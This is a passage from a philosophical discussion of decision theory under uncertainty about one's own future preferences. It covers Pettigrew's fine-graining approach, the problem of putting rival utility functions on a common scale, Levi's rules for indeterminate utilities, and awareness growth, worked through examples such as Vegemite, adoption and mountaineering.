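If the value-under-hypothesis rule isn't trivial, the agent can be unsure about the utilities of the finer outcomes too. Suppose she knows how much she would enjoy each fruit under each hypothesis, but doesn't know whether to use those amounts or their square roots as utilities. We can rescale the square roots so that 0 stays at 0 and 10 stays at 10, although this choice of a common scale needs its own defence. The mango is then worth 5 on the first view and √50, or about 7.07, on the second. If c is her credence in the second view, the mango is worth 5 + 2.07c.

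The durian is worth 5 on either view, so she should choose the mango if she has any credence in the cautious one. She might then doubt whether 7.07 is the right number. But if she is sure the mango is worth at least 5 and thinks it might be worth more, further doubts about its value can't reverse her choice.

The same averaging works in general. If a finer outcome might be worth 4 or 6, and she gives each equal credence, she can enter 5. If she then wonders whether the 4 should have been 3 or 5, again with equal credence, the average is still 5. So she can be uncertain at several levels and still decide, as long as she has credences at the last level she considers. The regress would be harmful only if she always had to consult another level before entering a number.

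Lewis's defence of Invariance required an endless supply of levels, because he needed possibilities so specific that each one included a claim about its own goodness. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* replies that believing rain tomorrow would be good doesn't commit anyone to a view about whether it would be good for rain to be good. It describes a framework by Richard Bradley and Christian List in which each possibility pairs a complete description of the facts with a complete account of how good those facts are. The framework contains no further claims about how good the accounts themselves are.

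Pettigrew's finer states have much the same structure. The original state gives the facts, and u_i assigns utilities to the original outcomes, not to outcomes that already include u_i. This stops the regress, but it prevents the agent from caring about which utility function she has. Giang does care, because he values seriousness but would like to care about frivolity a little more. He might count having a utility function that gives some weight to frivolity as a gain of 1 in every outcome.

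For many choices, leaving out this gain makes no difference. If Giang's credence that he cares about frivolity is 0.2 whatever he does, including the gain adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the expected utility of every act, so the ranking stays the same. But suppose he thinks a comedy course would raise the probability to 0.6. The gain then adds 0.6 to taking the course and only 0.2 to staying at home. If the course is otherwise worse by 0.3, he should take it, whereas the value-under-hypothesis rule ranks staying at home higher.

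Averaging can't remove every doubt. Someone who is unsure whether to maximise expected utility could divide her states again by which decision theory is correct. But she would still need a rule for combining the results, and if she takes a weighted average, she is already using the theory she doubts.

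## Putting rival utility functions on one scale

Fine-graining averages numbers from several utility functions, which makes sense only if those functions share a scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to calculating the Earth's mean surface temperature by averaging Celsius readings from the northern hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the southern. An agent can make the same mistake even if she knows exactly what she would prefer under each of her utility hypotheses.

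Suppose she is choosing between A and B and has two hypotheses about her utilities.

| | Credence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| u_2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

A has an expected utility of 0.6 and B has 0.4, so she should choose A. If we double u_2, the new function represents the same preferences, including preferences between gambles, because doubling is a positive affine transformation. But B now has an expected utility of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so she should choose B. If we multiply u_2 by k, B's expected utility is 0.4k, which is more than 0.6 when k is greater than 1.5. So she needs to know whether the difference between A and B would matter more than 1.5 times as much to her under u_2 as under u_1, and she can't work that out from her preferences under the two hypotheses.

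The zero matters less often. Adding 5 to every utility under u_2 adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 to both acts and changes nothing. This is true whenever her credence in each hypothesis is the same whichever act she supposes. It fails for the applicant whose decision to adopt was a sign of her tastes. Being a parent was worth 10 to her if High was true and −12 if Low was true, and declining was worth 0 either way. Her credence in High was 0.8 given that she applied and 0.2 given that she declined, so on evidential decision theory applying was worth 5.6. If we subtract 10 from both utilities under High, applying is worth 0 and declining −10 under that hypothesis, and her preference is the same as before. But now

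EU(apply) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−12) = −2.4

EU(decline) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

and she should decline. On causal decision theory her credence in High is 0.5 for both acts, so the subtraction lowers both by 5 and leaves the verdict alone. The evidential theorist therefore needs a common zero here as well as a common unit. The causal theorist needs one too when an act can change the agent's utilities.

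The agent can't average a utility of 4 for the toast if she would like Vegemite with a utility of −2 if she wouldn't unless the zero and the unit are the same under both hypotheses. It isn't enough that possible utilities "are all real numbers", as Pettigrew puts it in his 2015 paper. In the bet on toast, the status quo was worth 0 and losing £1 was worth −1 whether or not she would like Vegemite. Suppose everything would matter twice as much to her if she disliked it, so that the toast would be worth −4 and losing £1 would be worth −2. Her preferences under each hypothesis would stay the same, but if her credence that she would like it is 0.6, the value of the bet would drop from 0.3 to −0.3.

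### Anchoring the scale on shared outcomes

That version of the bet is implausible, because the agent is unsure only about her palate and has no reason to think that money matters more to people who dislike Vegemite. The status quo and the loss of a pound can therefore serve as anchors. Each anchor has the same utility under every hypothesis, and the two anchors differ in utility from each other. Once she has assigned numbers to both, only one of the functions that represent her preferences under a given hypothesis will match those numbers.

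Jacob Ross proposed a method like this in 2006 for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. As Pettigrew explains it, rival theories of rights may disagree about whether torturing ten people is worse than killing one, but they agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated. Two such outcomes can fix a common scale, as long as no theory considers them equally good.

Anchors are harder to find when the hypotheses differ in several ways. Suppose a woman who may move to the coast is unsure how much she values her friends. Under one hypothesis, a weekend with them is as good as losing £100 is bad. Under the other, it is twice as good as the loss is bad. Taking the badness of losing £100 as the unit, moving is worth 2 under the first hypothesis and −3 under the second. With equal credences, the mean is −0.5, so she should stay.

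She could instead assume that the weekend has the same value under both hypotheses. She then halves every number under the second hypothesis, which makes moving worth −1.5 there and 0.25 on average, so she should move. She can't tell from her preferences whether the second hypothesis is that she cares more about friends or that she cares less about money. If she is unsure how lonely she would be, it is better to hold the value of money fixed, since the hypotheses differ about loneliness. But she has to make this judgment about her own psychology before she can do the calculation.

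### Equalising the ranges

The zero-one rule sets the scale without anchors, giving the worst outcome under each hypothesis a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The functions in the A and B example are already scaled this way, so the rule supports choosing A.

A third option, C, is as far below B as B is below A under u_1, and halfway between A and B under u_2. Adding C doubles the range of u_1, so the rule shrinks the gap between A and B under u_1.

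| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u_2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility | | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

B now beats A. Adding C has reversed her choice between them, even though C is the worst of the three options and she will not choose it.

She could avoid this by including every outcome she can think of, available or not, but then her utilities depend on her imagination. Pettigrew describes Michael, who keeps dreaming up more horrifying forms of torture. Each new horror gets a utility of 0 and pushes everything above it closer to 1, so his utility for a lemon ice cream rises. Kimmy keeps imagining more wonderful lives, and her utility for ordinary pleasures falls. Pettigrew objects that people can't make things better or worse for themselves just by imagining other possibilities.

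The rule also gives an odd result in the bet on toast. The utilities in the agent's table run from −1 to 4 if she would like Vegemite and from −2 to 0 if she would dislike it. After the rule equalises the ranges, losing £1 lowers her utility by 1/5 = 0.2 in the first case and 1/2 = 0.5 in the second. She would need to be about 71% confident that she would like the toast before betting, up from 50%, only because the rule makes a pound more valuable to people who dislike Vegemite.

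More generally, the rule gives the gap between best and worst equal weight under every hypothesis. An agent may be unsure whether she cares intensely about a decision or hardly at all, and the rule ignores that difference.

### One agent and one quantity

Schulz suggests, in a note to *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, that a single person may not face this problem. Someone who wonders whether she prefers something greatly or only slightly plausibly has a fixed scale in mind, because she evaluates both possibilities from one standpoint. If Katherine thought that she either mildly wanted another child or strongly opposed having one, then in describing her doubt this way she would already have compared the strengths of the two possible preferences.

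This is a good reply on the realist reading of decision theory. Pettigrew thinks we can identify the strength of a desire by its effects. The more strongly someone desires an outcome, the more she hopes for it, the more disappointed she is to learn she won't get it, and the greater the risks she will take for it. So if she keeps her unit fixed and doubles u_2, she moves to a different hypothesis, on which her desires are stronger. A constructivist can't draw this distinction, because u_2 and its double represent the same preferences.

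However, she can't learn from realism alone how strong the desires are. Utility is usually measured by finding which gambles someone would accept, but that can't help here, because doubling a utility function doesn't change any choice between gambles. Hope and disappointment are more promising. Schulz borrows from Ross the idea that an attitude like disappointment can be warranted to a greater or lesser degree. The agent could ask how much disappointment would be warranted at missing A if u_1 were her utility function, and how much at missing B if u_2 were.

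Asking about warranted disappointment lets her avoid relying on people's actual reactions, which can be out of proportion. Someone may cry over a football match and stay calm about losing their job. But to judge how much disappointment is warranted, she needs some idea of how much she would have lost, which is what she was trying to measure. She can probably use the test to distinguish a mild regret from a disaster, but she is unlikely to learn from it whether k is 1.4 or 1.6.

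Jennifer Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) offers a related solution for people who are unsure about moral value. Carr's agent has credences in narrower hypotheses about value instead of whole moral theories, so she never has to compare different theories' units. In these hypotheses, a description such as "the value of this option" picks out the quantity. Similarly, we can average our guesses about the height of the tallest person in a building without knowing who that person is. "My utility for this outcome is x" seems to be a hypothesis of this kind.

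But heights are measured in metres, and the agent still has to say what unit x is measured in. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a response to Carr, argues that comparisons of value need justifying even when they aren't between theories, so Carr's method doesn't remove that need, though the method can be put into practice. The objection seems right for utilities too. An agent who thinks the toast's utility is 4 if she likes Vegemite and −2 if she doesn't must have some reason for choosing 4 rather than 8. She has one if she can compare the toast with losing a pound under both hypotheses, but then the anchors justify the comparison and the description adds nothing.

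She also can't simply treat the scale as one more unknown. Suppose she measures everything in units of u_1 and gives equal credence to k being 1 and 2.5. The mean of k is 1.75, so B is worth 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7, more than A's 0.6. If she measures in units of u_2 instead, she multiplies u_1 by either 1 or 1/2.5 = 0.4, with a mean of 0.7. A is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, more than B's 0.4. Her uncertainty is the same in both cases, but which option she should choose depends on the unit. To average over k, she needs a unit that she can hold fixed while both functions vary, such as the badness of losing a pound.

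### Comparing earlier and later selves

A single standpoint is hardest to find when the agent's hypotheses are about what she would value after her values changed. Pettigrew discusses this problem at length because his own theory adds up the utilities of different selves. In one example, Aneri now gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work a utility of 5. If she joined the police, she would come to value police work at 10 and conservation work at 1. If her present values get weight α and her later values get weight 1 − α, joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α). Conservation work wouldn't change her values, so it is worth 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7.

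Those numbers need a common zero. If we subtract 5 from both of her later utilities as a police officer, her preferences as an officer stay the same, but joining the police is now worth 3α + 5(1 − α), which is less than 5 whenever α is above zero. The subtraction changes the value of only one of the two options because Aneri will have those later utilities only if she joins the police.

She might look for anchors among things that her career won't affect, such as ice cream. Suppose that, both now and later, chocolate adds 1 to the utility of any outcome and vanilla adds nothing. The utility of eating chocolate ice cream can still change, because it also depends on the rest of the life in which she eats it. If she now thinks the two careers equally likely, it is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. Once she knows she is an officer, it is 11. The difference between chocolate and vanilla is 1 at both times,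 so it gives her a common unit but not a common zero.

John Harsanyi's method of empathetic preferences would supply both. Aneri ranks pairs of a person and an outcome by imagining, for example, being her friend Ben with one outcome and being her friend Camille with another. When she considers only outcomes for Ben, her ranking must agree with his own, and likewise for Camille. She can then measure the utility of every pair by finding which gambles over pairs she considers equally good. This puts Ben's and Camille's utilities on one scale.

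She could try the same with two of her selves. But Pettigrew doubts that he could tell whether it would be worse to be himself now and lose his job or to be his future self as a parent and see his child lose theirs, and if L. A. Paul is right about transformative experience, he can't. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine whether the method could help compare different people's well-being on the view that well-being consists in getting what one prefers. They find extended preferences easier to make sense of than critics had supposed. But they argue that a theory built on these preferences will contradict the ordinary version of that view, yield too few comparisons between people, or take on other odd commitments.

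Pettigrew's own proposal is more modest. He calls it the matching intervals solution, and it asks a person to compare a change in how much she values one outcome with the difference between two outcomes at a single time. Take a milder version of Aneri's case, in which her present utilities are these:

| | Vanilla | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 3 | 4 |
| Conservation | 5 | 6 |

After joining the police, she judges that being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream has risen in value by 1, the amount chocolate used to add, so its later utility is 5. She also judges that being a conservation officer who eats vanilla has fallen by the same amount, so its later utility is 4. These two judgments fix her whole later utility function. If another scale for her later preferences gives these outcomes 30 and 10, we divide every number on that scale by 20 and add 3.5.

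The method still requires comparing selves, since judging that a value has risen by 1 is such a comparison. But it replaces a hard question about the absolute strength of two people's desires with one that a person who remembers her old values might be able to answer. Aneri, however, has to choose before she can make these judgments, so she can only form credences about what she would later say, perhaps by asking officers how much their own values have changed.

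### Deriving the scale from preferences under uncertainty

Another strategy starts with preferences the agent has while she is still uncertain. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, asks how to rank options when one is unsure which axiology, or theory of moral value, is true. He proves that if the overall ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and a Pareto condition, one option ranks above another exactly when it has the higher expected value across the axiologies. Roughly, the Pareto condition requires one option to rank above another overall if it is at least as good on every axiology and better on at least one that might be true.

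His proof uses state-dependent utility theory, which economists developed for cases where a prize's value depends on the state in which someone receives it. He replaces states with axiologies, and we can use utility hypotheses instead. The agent's attitude to one uncertain choice can then fix a common unit. If she has credences of 0.6 in u_1 and 0.4 in u_2 and is indifferent between A and B, the gap between A and B must be 1.5 times as large under u_2 as under u_1, because 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5.

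She wanted the unit so that she could decide between A and B, so she can't rely on that decision to find it. But she may have a firm view about a simpler choice that depends on the same two hypotheses. She can use that view to find the unit, then apply the unit to the harder choice. The method doesn't help someone who is equally unsure about every choice.

The axioms also require completeness, so the agent must already be able to rank A against B when each is better under a different hypothesis. Someone who has no idea how the stakes compare can't do this. Riedener acknowledges that his basic theorem presupposes precise comparisons between all axiologies. He thinks comparisons are generally possible but that some plausible axiologies may not be precisely comparable, so he extends the theorem to allow for this. The basic theorem therefore supports averaging for an agent who can make the comparisons,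 but doesn't provide a way to make them.

It also takes the probabilities of the axiologies as given. This matters because we can't infer an agent's credences from her choices alone, as with the bet on toast. In the A and B example, the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4 could reflect credences of 0.6 and 0.4 with equal gaps, or credences of 0.5 each with a gap 1.5 times as large under u_1.

Watching her respond to evidence wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose she learns something twice as likely under u_2 as under u_1. On the first description, her credences become 3/7 and 4/7, and with equal gaps B beats A by a ratio of 4 to 3. On the second, they become 1/3 and 2/3, but the gap under u_1 is 1.5 times as large, so the ratio is again 4 to 3.

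Two kinds of extra information would let us separate her credences from her utilities. One is that some outcome has the same value under both hypotheses. If a pound is worth the same to her whether or not she likes Vegemite, we can find her credence by asking what odds she would accept on a small bet that she likes it.

The other is a known chance. Suppose a genetic test could tell her the chance that she would like Vegemite, and she would be indifferent to a free slice of the toast if that chance were 1/3. Then liking it must be twice as good as disliking it is bad, as with utilities of 4 and −2. Once that ratio is known, her choices without the test reveal her own credence. For example, if she is indifferent to the original bet, her credence must be 0.5. This works only if she can predict what she would choose in a situation she isn't in.

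Riedener argues that the idea of a probability distribution over axiologies itself needs explaining. He offers an explanation and then drops the assumption that the probabilities are given. A realist about credences has less need of such an explanation, but still can't work out how confident the agent is from state-dependent preferences alone.

### Carrying over other people's utilities

The applicant in Pettigrew's adoption example takes the parents' utilities of 10, 3 and −12 as her own possible utilities. This assumes that the parents' utilities are all on the same scale as hers.

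Some differences of scale would not change her decision. If one of her units were worth two of every parent's, she would halve all the numbers, and the mean would go from −0.8 to −0.4. That is still below the 0 she gives to not applying, so she should still decline. But the parents' zero may not be the childless life that she scores as 0. If their zero were a life worth 1 to her, she would add 1 to each number, the mean would be 0.2 and she should apply. She should also apply if only the unhappy parents used a smaller unit, so that their −12 was worth −6 on her scale, because the mean would then be 0.3 × (−6) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.

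Ordinary ratings make such errors likely. Pettigrew notes that some people who suffer a calamity report lower well-being at first but soon return to roughly their old score. This may be because they have now seen worse possibilities and rate their lives against a wider range. Parenthood could also widen the range.

Suppose a woman rates her life from 0 to 10, where 0 is the worst life she can imagine and 10 is the best. Before she has a child, those two lives are worth −20 and 20 on a fixed scale and her own life is worth 0, so she rates it 5. Afterwards she can imagine losing the child, so the worst life is worth −60, while the best is still worth 20. If her own life is still worth 0, it is now 60/80 of the way from worst to best, and she rates it 7.5. Someone who took the new rating at face value would think that becoming a parent had made her life much better.

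She could get better information by asking parents to compare parenthood with something she knows. If a mother says being a parent is worth three times as much to her as her career, and the applicant values her own career at 4, the applicant might put parenthood at 12. But having a child may have halved how much the mother values her career. Parenthood would then be worth only 1.5 times what the mother's career used to be worth to her, and the applicant should put it at 6. Asking more parents won't correct this if parenthood affects most of them in the same way.

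The applicant can learn what proportion of parents are glad they had children without a common scale. If 70% are glad and the good cases average 4 for her, she should apply only if the bad cases average no worse than about −9.3, since 0.7 × 4 ≈ 0.3 × 9.33. To check this, she has to convert the unhappiness of the other 30% of parents into her own units.

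## Indeterminate utilities, unforeseen outcomes and reluctance to try the unknown

An applicant who has converted every parent's answer into her own units still needs a precise credence in each utility hypothesis, and she has to choose according to the average. John Collins thinks this is too restrictive. In his view, a rational agent can be neophobic, which Randell explains as preferring a known outcome to an unknown one of equal value, or neophilic, preferring the unknown one.

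### Avoiding the unfamiliar

Suppose the agent can have toast with marmalade, which is worth exactly 1 to her, or toast with Vegemite, which is worth 4 if she would like it and −2 if she wouldn't. If her credence that she would like it is 0.5, the Vegemite also has a mean utility of 1, so fine-graining implies that she should be indifferent. A neophobe takes the marmalade, and would do so even if the Vegemite came with a gift worth 0.1.

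Ordinary dislike of risk doesn't explain this choice, because utilities derived from an agent's choices between gambles already reflect that dislike. She might be indifferent between the marmalade and a coin toss for one of two familiar foods, worth 4 and −2, yet turn down the Vegemite. Daniel Ellsberg described a similar pattern. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins.

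She could try to put her reluctance into the table by subtracting 0.5 from every outcome in which she eats something new. The Vegemite would then be worth 3.5 or −2.5, with a mean of 0.5, and she should take the marmalade. This works for someone who dislikes novelty itself. If a reliable test showed that she would like Vegemite, such a person would still value it at 3.5 rather than 4. But another neophobe might dislike only choosing without knowing, and would lose all her reluctance on hearing the result. It is hard to see which outcomes she should subtract from, because each finer state already specifies whether she would like Vegemite, and her uncertainty is about which state is true.

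### Levi's rule for indeterminate utilities

Collins suggests that Isaac Levi's decision theory might accommodate her. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, allows an agent to have a set of credence functions and a set of utility functions. He calls a function permissible if she hasn't ruled it out as a basis for choosing. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one pairing of a permissible credence function with a permissible utility function. A rational agent chooses only E-admissible options. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, notes that this amounts to maximising expected utility when each set has one member.

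Both sets are convex, so any mixture of two permissible utility functions is also permissible. If the agent can't rule out a utility of 4 or −2 for the Vegemite, every number in between is permissible too. Marmalade is best if Vegemite's utility is below 1 and Vegemite if it is above 1, so both are E-admissible.

The permissible functions aren't hypotheses about a hidden fact, so she has no credences in them and nothing to average. With fine-graining and a credence of 0.7 that she would like it, the Vegemite is worth 2.2 and she has to choose it, but under Levi's rule she may choose either option. When two options have equal means, adding a gift worth 0.1 to one breaks the tie, but under Levi's rule both remain E-admissible.

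This permits her to avoid the Vegemite but doesn't explain why she would prefer to. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) makes the same point about Ellsberg's urns, where indeterminate beliefs permit the usual choices but don't explain why anyone would definitely prefer them. Levi fills this gap with a second step, in which the agent may choose among the E-admissible options by security. This can mean picking the one with the highest minimum expected utility. The minimum is 1 for the marmalade and −2 for the Vegemite, so she takes the marmalade. Levi doesn't require anyone to use security, and a neophile could instead pick the option with the highest maximum, which is the Vegemite.

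Security makes the neophobe very cautious. Adding a gift worth 2.5 to the Vegemite would raise its minimum utility only to 0.5, so she would still take the marmalade, even though the Vegemite and gift would average 3.5 with equal credences. Her caution is easier to defend if she can narrow the range of permissible utilities.

Levi's main example applies the rule to three options. He uses dollar prizes and a range of probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same for a range of utilities. Suppose the agent can have an unfamiliar salty dish, an unfamiliar sweet dish or nothing, and the permissible utility functions are u_1, u_2 and all their mixtures.

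| | u_1 | u_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Salty dish | 55 | −45 |
| Sweet dish | −45 | 55 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

When a mixture gives u_1 a weight of x, the salty dish is worth 100x − 45 and the sweet dish is worth 55 − 100x. These values add up to 10, so at least one dish is always worth 5 or more. Going hungry is therefore never the best option, so she is not permitted to choose it. But if the salty dish is the only food on offer, both eating it and going hungry are E-admissible, and she goes hungry on grounds of security.

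So she may turn down the salty dish when it is the only dish offered and accept it when a sweet dish is offered too. Many theorists would call this inconsistent, because they think an option that is acceptable on a long menu should be acceptable on a shorter one. Levi replies that choosing the dish doesn't commit her to judging it better than the alternatives, since she can't compare them all.

He also rejects a more lenient rule, maximality, which allows any option unless some single alternative beats it on every permissible function. Maximality allows going hungry, because each dish is worse than nothing on some functions. Levi objects that the rule ignores how much is at stake. If we lower every payoff from the dishes by 10, to 45 and −55, it still allows all three options. Under his own rule the change matters, because going hungry is now best whenever x is between 0.45 and 0.55.

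A thorough neophobe would probably want to skip both dishes even with the original numbers. Skipping both is hard to defend, because she could toss a fair coin to decide which dish to eat, and the toss would be worth 5 on every permissible function. Levi's theory therefore permits her reluctance only when it might be for the best.

Any rule for agents with indeterminate utilities will probably have some odd results. Doody argues in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that no theory of choice under uncertainty with incommensurable values can satisfy a handful of constraints that each seem plausible. This is a reason to keep averaging unless the agent really has no determinate utility. Someone who has never tried Vegemite probably has a determinate utility for it, so she can form credences about what that utility is. Levi's rule is more natural for a prospective parent whose values don't yet settle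 how much family life should count against her work. Dividing the states more finely can't supply the missing utility, so she needs a rule other than averaging.

### A range of credences

An agent may accept that there is a fact about how much she would like Vegemite but have too little evidence to settle on a single credence about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi was motivated partly by his belief that "it is sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement". *Making transformative decisions* (2024) gives a reason why this lack of evidence might last. It argues that evidence from other people can help someone recognise what is desirable but can't settle what she herself desires.

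Suppose every value of q from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible. The coin-toss bet on toast is worth 3q − 1.5, which ranges from −0.6 to 0.6. On a permissive rule such as Levi's, she may take the bet or refuse it. On a strict rule that maximises the minimum expected utility, she must refuse, because refusing is worth 0 and the bet could be worth −0.6. Levi reports that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin favour the strict rule. Some philosophers say instead that it can be indeterminate whether an act is permissible, but Adam Bales questions how such a judgement could guide anyone's choice.

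These rules disagree only when the range includes the break-even point of 0.5. If more evidence narrowed the range to between 0.55 and 0.7, the bet would be worth at least 0.15, and she should take it under either rule.

Levi calls the credence of an agent like this indeterminate. He uses "imprecise" for the credence of someone who has a single credence but can't tell exactly what it is, although many philosophers use "imprecise" for both. An agent whose credence is imprecise in Levi's sense doesn't need a new rule, but she does have to choose as though one value of q were hers. A side bet can test whether she does. A friend will give her something worth 1.6 if she turns out to dislike Vegemite, and she will give him something worth 1.4 if she likes it. The side bet is worth 1.6(1 − q) − 1.4q = 1.6 − 3q. Refusing the bet on toast makes sense only if q is at most 0.5, and refusing the side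 bet makes sense only if q is at least about 0.53, so no single credence justifies refusing both.

An agent with an indeterminate credence can refuse both bets. Under the strict rule, she must refuse both if she considers them one at a time, since the side bet could be worth as little as −0.5. But together the bets are worth (3q − 1.5) + (1.6 − 3q) = 0.1 whatever q is, so by refusing both she gives up a certain gain in expected utility. Peter Walley worried about a case like this. Levi answers that an agent who expects both offers should consider them together, and she would then see that taking both is better than taking neither. If she had no idea that a second offer was coming, Levi doesn't think she did anything wrong.

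She can also make some decisions without settling on a value for q. A free taste of Vegemite before the bet is worth at least 0.45 to her on every permissible credence (q from 0.3 to 0.7), so she should accept it. An agent may therefore have a decisive reason to find out more about something even when she can't decide whether to try it.

Removing the range by spreading credence evenly over the values of q would be a mistake. It would give her an overall credence of 0.5, at which the bet exactly breaks even, but her problem was that her evidence didn't support a precise credence.

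### No probabilities and no bounds

Someone with a range of credences still has some information. Bykvist and Stefánsson's texture fetishist has less if she thinks the value of an experience could be arbitrarily high or low and assigns no probability to any of the possibilities.

The early steps of fine-graining still work. She can list hypotheses of the form "this experience is worth x to me", one for each real number x, and the value-under-hypothesis rule then gives each finer outcome a utility. She gets stuck at the last step because she has no credences to weight those utilities, and dividing the states further would only add more utilities she can't weight.

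She could turn to a rule that doesn't use probabilities. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains one that Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for people whose evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. The agent scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst possible utilities:

score = α × best + (1 − α) × worst

The weight α is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more optimistic agents. If a free slice of toast with Vegemite could be worth anything from −2 to 4, its score is 4α − 2(1 − α) = 6α − 2. Declining it scores 0, so an agent should eat it if α is greater than 1/3.

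This agent has no best or worst case to put in the formula. Suppose α is 0.4 and we approximate her view with very wide bounds. If the utility could be anything from −L to L, the score is 0.4L − 0.6L = −0.2L, so she should decline. If it could be anything from −L to 2L, the score is 0.8L − 0.6L = 0.2L, so she should accept. However large L is, the decision depends on how far the range extends above zero compared with below it, and she has no opinion about that.

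Levi's rule does apply to her, since she can treat every real number as a permissible utility for the experience, but it then permits both trying and declining it. Adding security makes things worse. Because there is no limit to how bad the experience could be, she would have to avoid any act that might lead to it when a safer act was available. For example, if the experience were parenthood, she would have to turn down a first date because it might lead to having a child.

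So neither a more detailed decision table nor a familiar rule for choosing under ignorance helps this agent. But few people are in her position. Someone who thinks Vegemite is more likely to be mildly unpleasant than to be worse than losing her home is already judging probabilities, and most people would rule out the second possibility entirely. An agent who has no such opinions about parenthood could form some by talking to parents, unless she thinks that nothing they tell her bears on how parenthood would feel to her.

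### When risk is part of the experience

A different problem arises if the value of an experience depends on its danger. The mountaineer who valued surviving a dangerous climb at 10 valued the same climb without danger at only 6. Suppose dying is worth −300 and the dangerous climb carries a 1% chance of death. If survival were worth 6 either way, the dangerous climb would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × (−300) = 2.94, and she should prefer the safe one. But because she values surviving danger at 10, the dangerous climb has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−300) = 6.9, and she should prefer it. She would therefore turn down a free offer to make the climb safe, even though she doesn't want to die.

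Her preference violates a principle that Stefánsson and Bradley, in *How Valuable are Chances?*, call Chance Neutrality. It holds that once we take it as given that something happens, or that it doesn't, an agent should not care what its chance of happening was. They prove that Chance Neutrality leads to von Neumann and Morgenstern's treatment of gambles if we add the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. The idea is easy to see in a simple gamble. If the chance of winning is c, the agent's credence in winning is also c, so the gamble is worth

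c × v(win, when the chance was c) + (1 − c) × v(lose, when the chance was c)

where v measures how much she values each result. Under Chance Neutrality we can drop both mentions of the chance, which leaves c × v(win) + (1 − c) × v(lose). The value of the gamble then rises in a straight line with the chance of winning. Someone who enjoys winning a raffle more because it was a long shot doesn't value chances this way, even if the prize is worthless.

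Randell extends the point from sport to other transformative experiences. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as some of her colleagues. If she keeps caring about her students, she can take pride in having resisted, which she couldn't do if the risk had never been real. But Randell also accepts that some risks only make an experience worse, such as the dangers to a child that a parent can't control. Few people would value parenthood less without those dangers.

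We can represent the mountaineer by including her chance of a fatal fall in the state. One finer state would be "the chance of a fatal fall is 1%, she doesn't fall, and her utility function is u_i". Each candidate utility function must then assign numbers to outcomes that include chances. Pettigrew's outcomes already combine an act with a state, so if one route is always dangerous and the other always safe, naming the route is enough to specify the danger. He suggested a solution of this kind to Randell.

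This doesn't answer Randell's objection about measurement, which is that a climb the mountaineer is sure to survive isn't dangerous. One could reply that she can be certain afterwards that she survived a dangerous climb. Randell thinks that writing the risk into the outcome follows the letter of the theory but not its spirit. Randell seems right that no one could offer the mountaineer this outcome as a guaranteed prize. A realist can accept that and look for other evidence of how much the mountaineer values it, such as how disappointed she would be to learn that the ropes had made a fall impossible. Constructivists have a bigger problem, because they derive utilities from preferences between gambles.

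Including chances in the descriptions of outcomes also makes expected utility theory easier to satisfy. The neophobe could describe the bad result as "eating something horrible after choosing blindly" and give it an especially low utility, and her refusal would then be rational under the theory. If any agent may do this for any choice, the theory rules out very little. Describing outcomes this way is reasonable when we have independent evidence that the agent cares about the chance itself, as we do for climbers who say that removing the danger would spoil the climb.

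The agent might try to avoid the measurement problem by asking other people, whose reported utilities would already include the value they place on risk. Randell answers that these people must then have measured their utilities in some other way, and she doubts that a suitable method exists. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for example, represents an agent's attitude to risk with a separate function rather than including it in the utilities of outcomes. Randell adds that someone who relies on these reports may never think about the risks herself, and may be less prepared for them. This second worry depends on how people use the reports, since a future teacher can ask her colleagues what nearly made them give up as well as how much they value the job.

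### Outcomes the agent has not thought of

So far, the agent has always been able to describe the outcome she is unsure about. She doesn't know how Vegemite tastes, but she can ask how much "I eat toast with Vegemite" is worth to her. Sometimes she can't ask, because the possibility has never occurred to her. When an agent comes to consider more outcomes possible, decision theorists call this awareness growth. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, whom Villiger cites, argue that the difficulty with transformative experience is an instance of the more general problem of how to act rationally when one's awareness may grow.

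Pettigrew claims that an agent can list utility hypotheses because she knows what numbers are. This doesn't help with unforeseen outcomes, because if an outcome isn't in her table, none of her candidate utility functions assigns a number to it.

Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that she would like Vegemite, so the toast has a mean utility of 1.6 and the bet is worth 0.3. She then realises for the first time that she might be allergic to it, which would have a utility of −10. She can't find her new credences by conditioning on evidence, because she had no credence in an allergy before. One option is to give the allergy a credence of 0.05 and keep the old possibilities in the same ratio, at 0.57 and 0.38. The mean falls to 0.57 × 4 − 0.38 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.02, and the bet is worth only 0.01. Once she has thought of the allergy, fine-graining works as before, but keeping the old ratio is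 a further assumption. It would be wrong if thinking of an allergy also gave her reason to expect a nastier taste.

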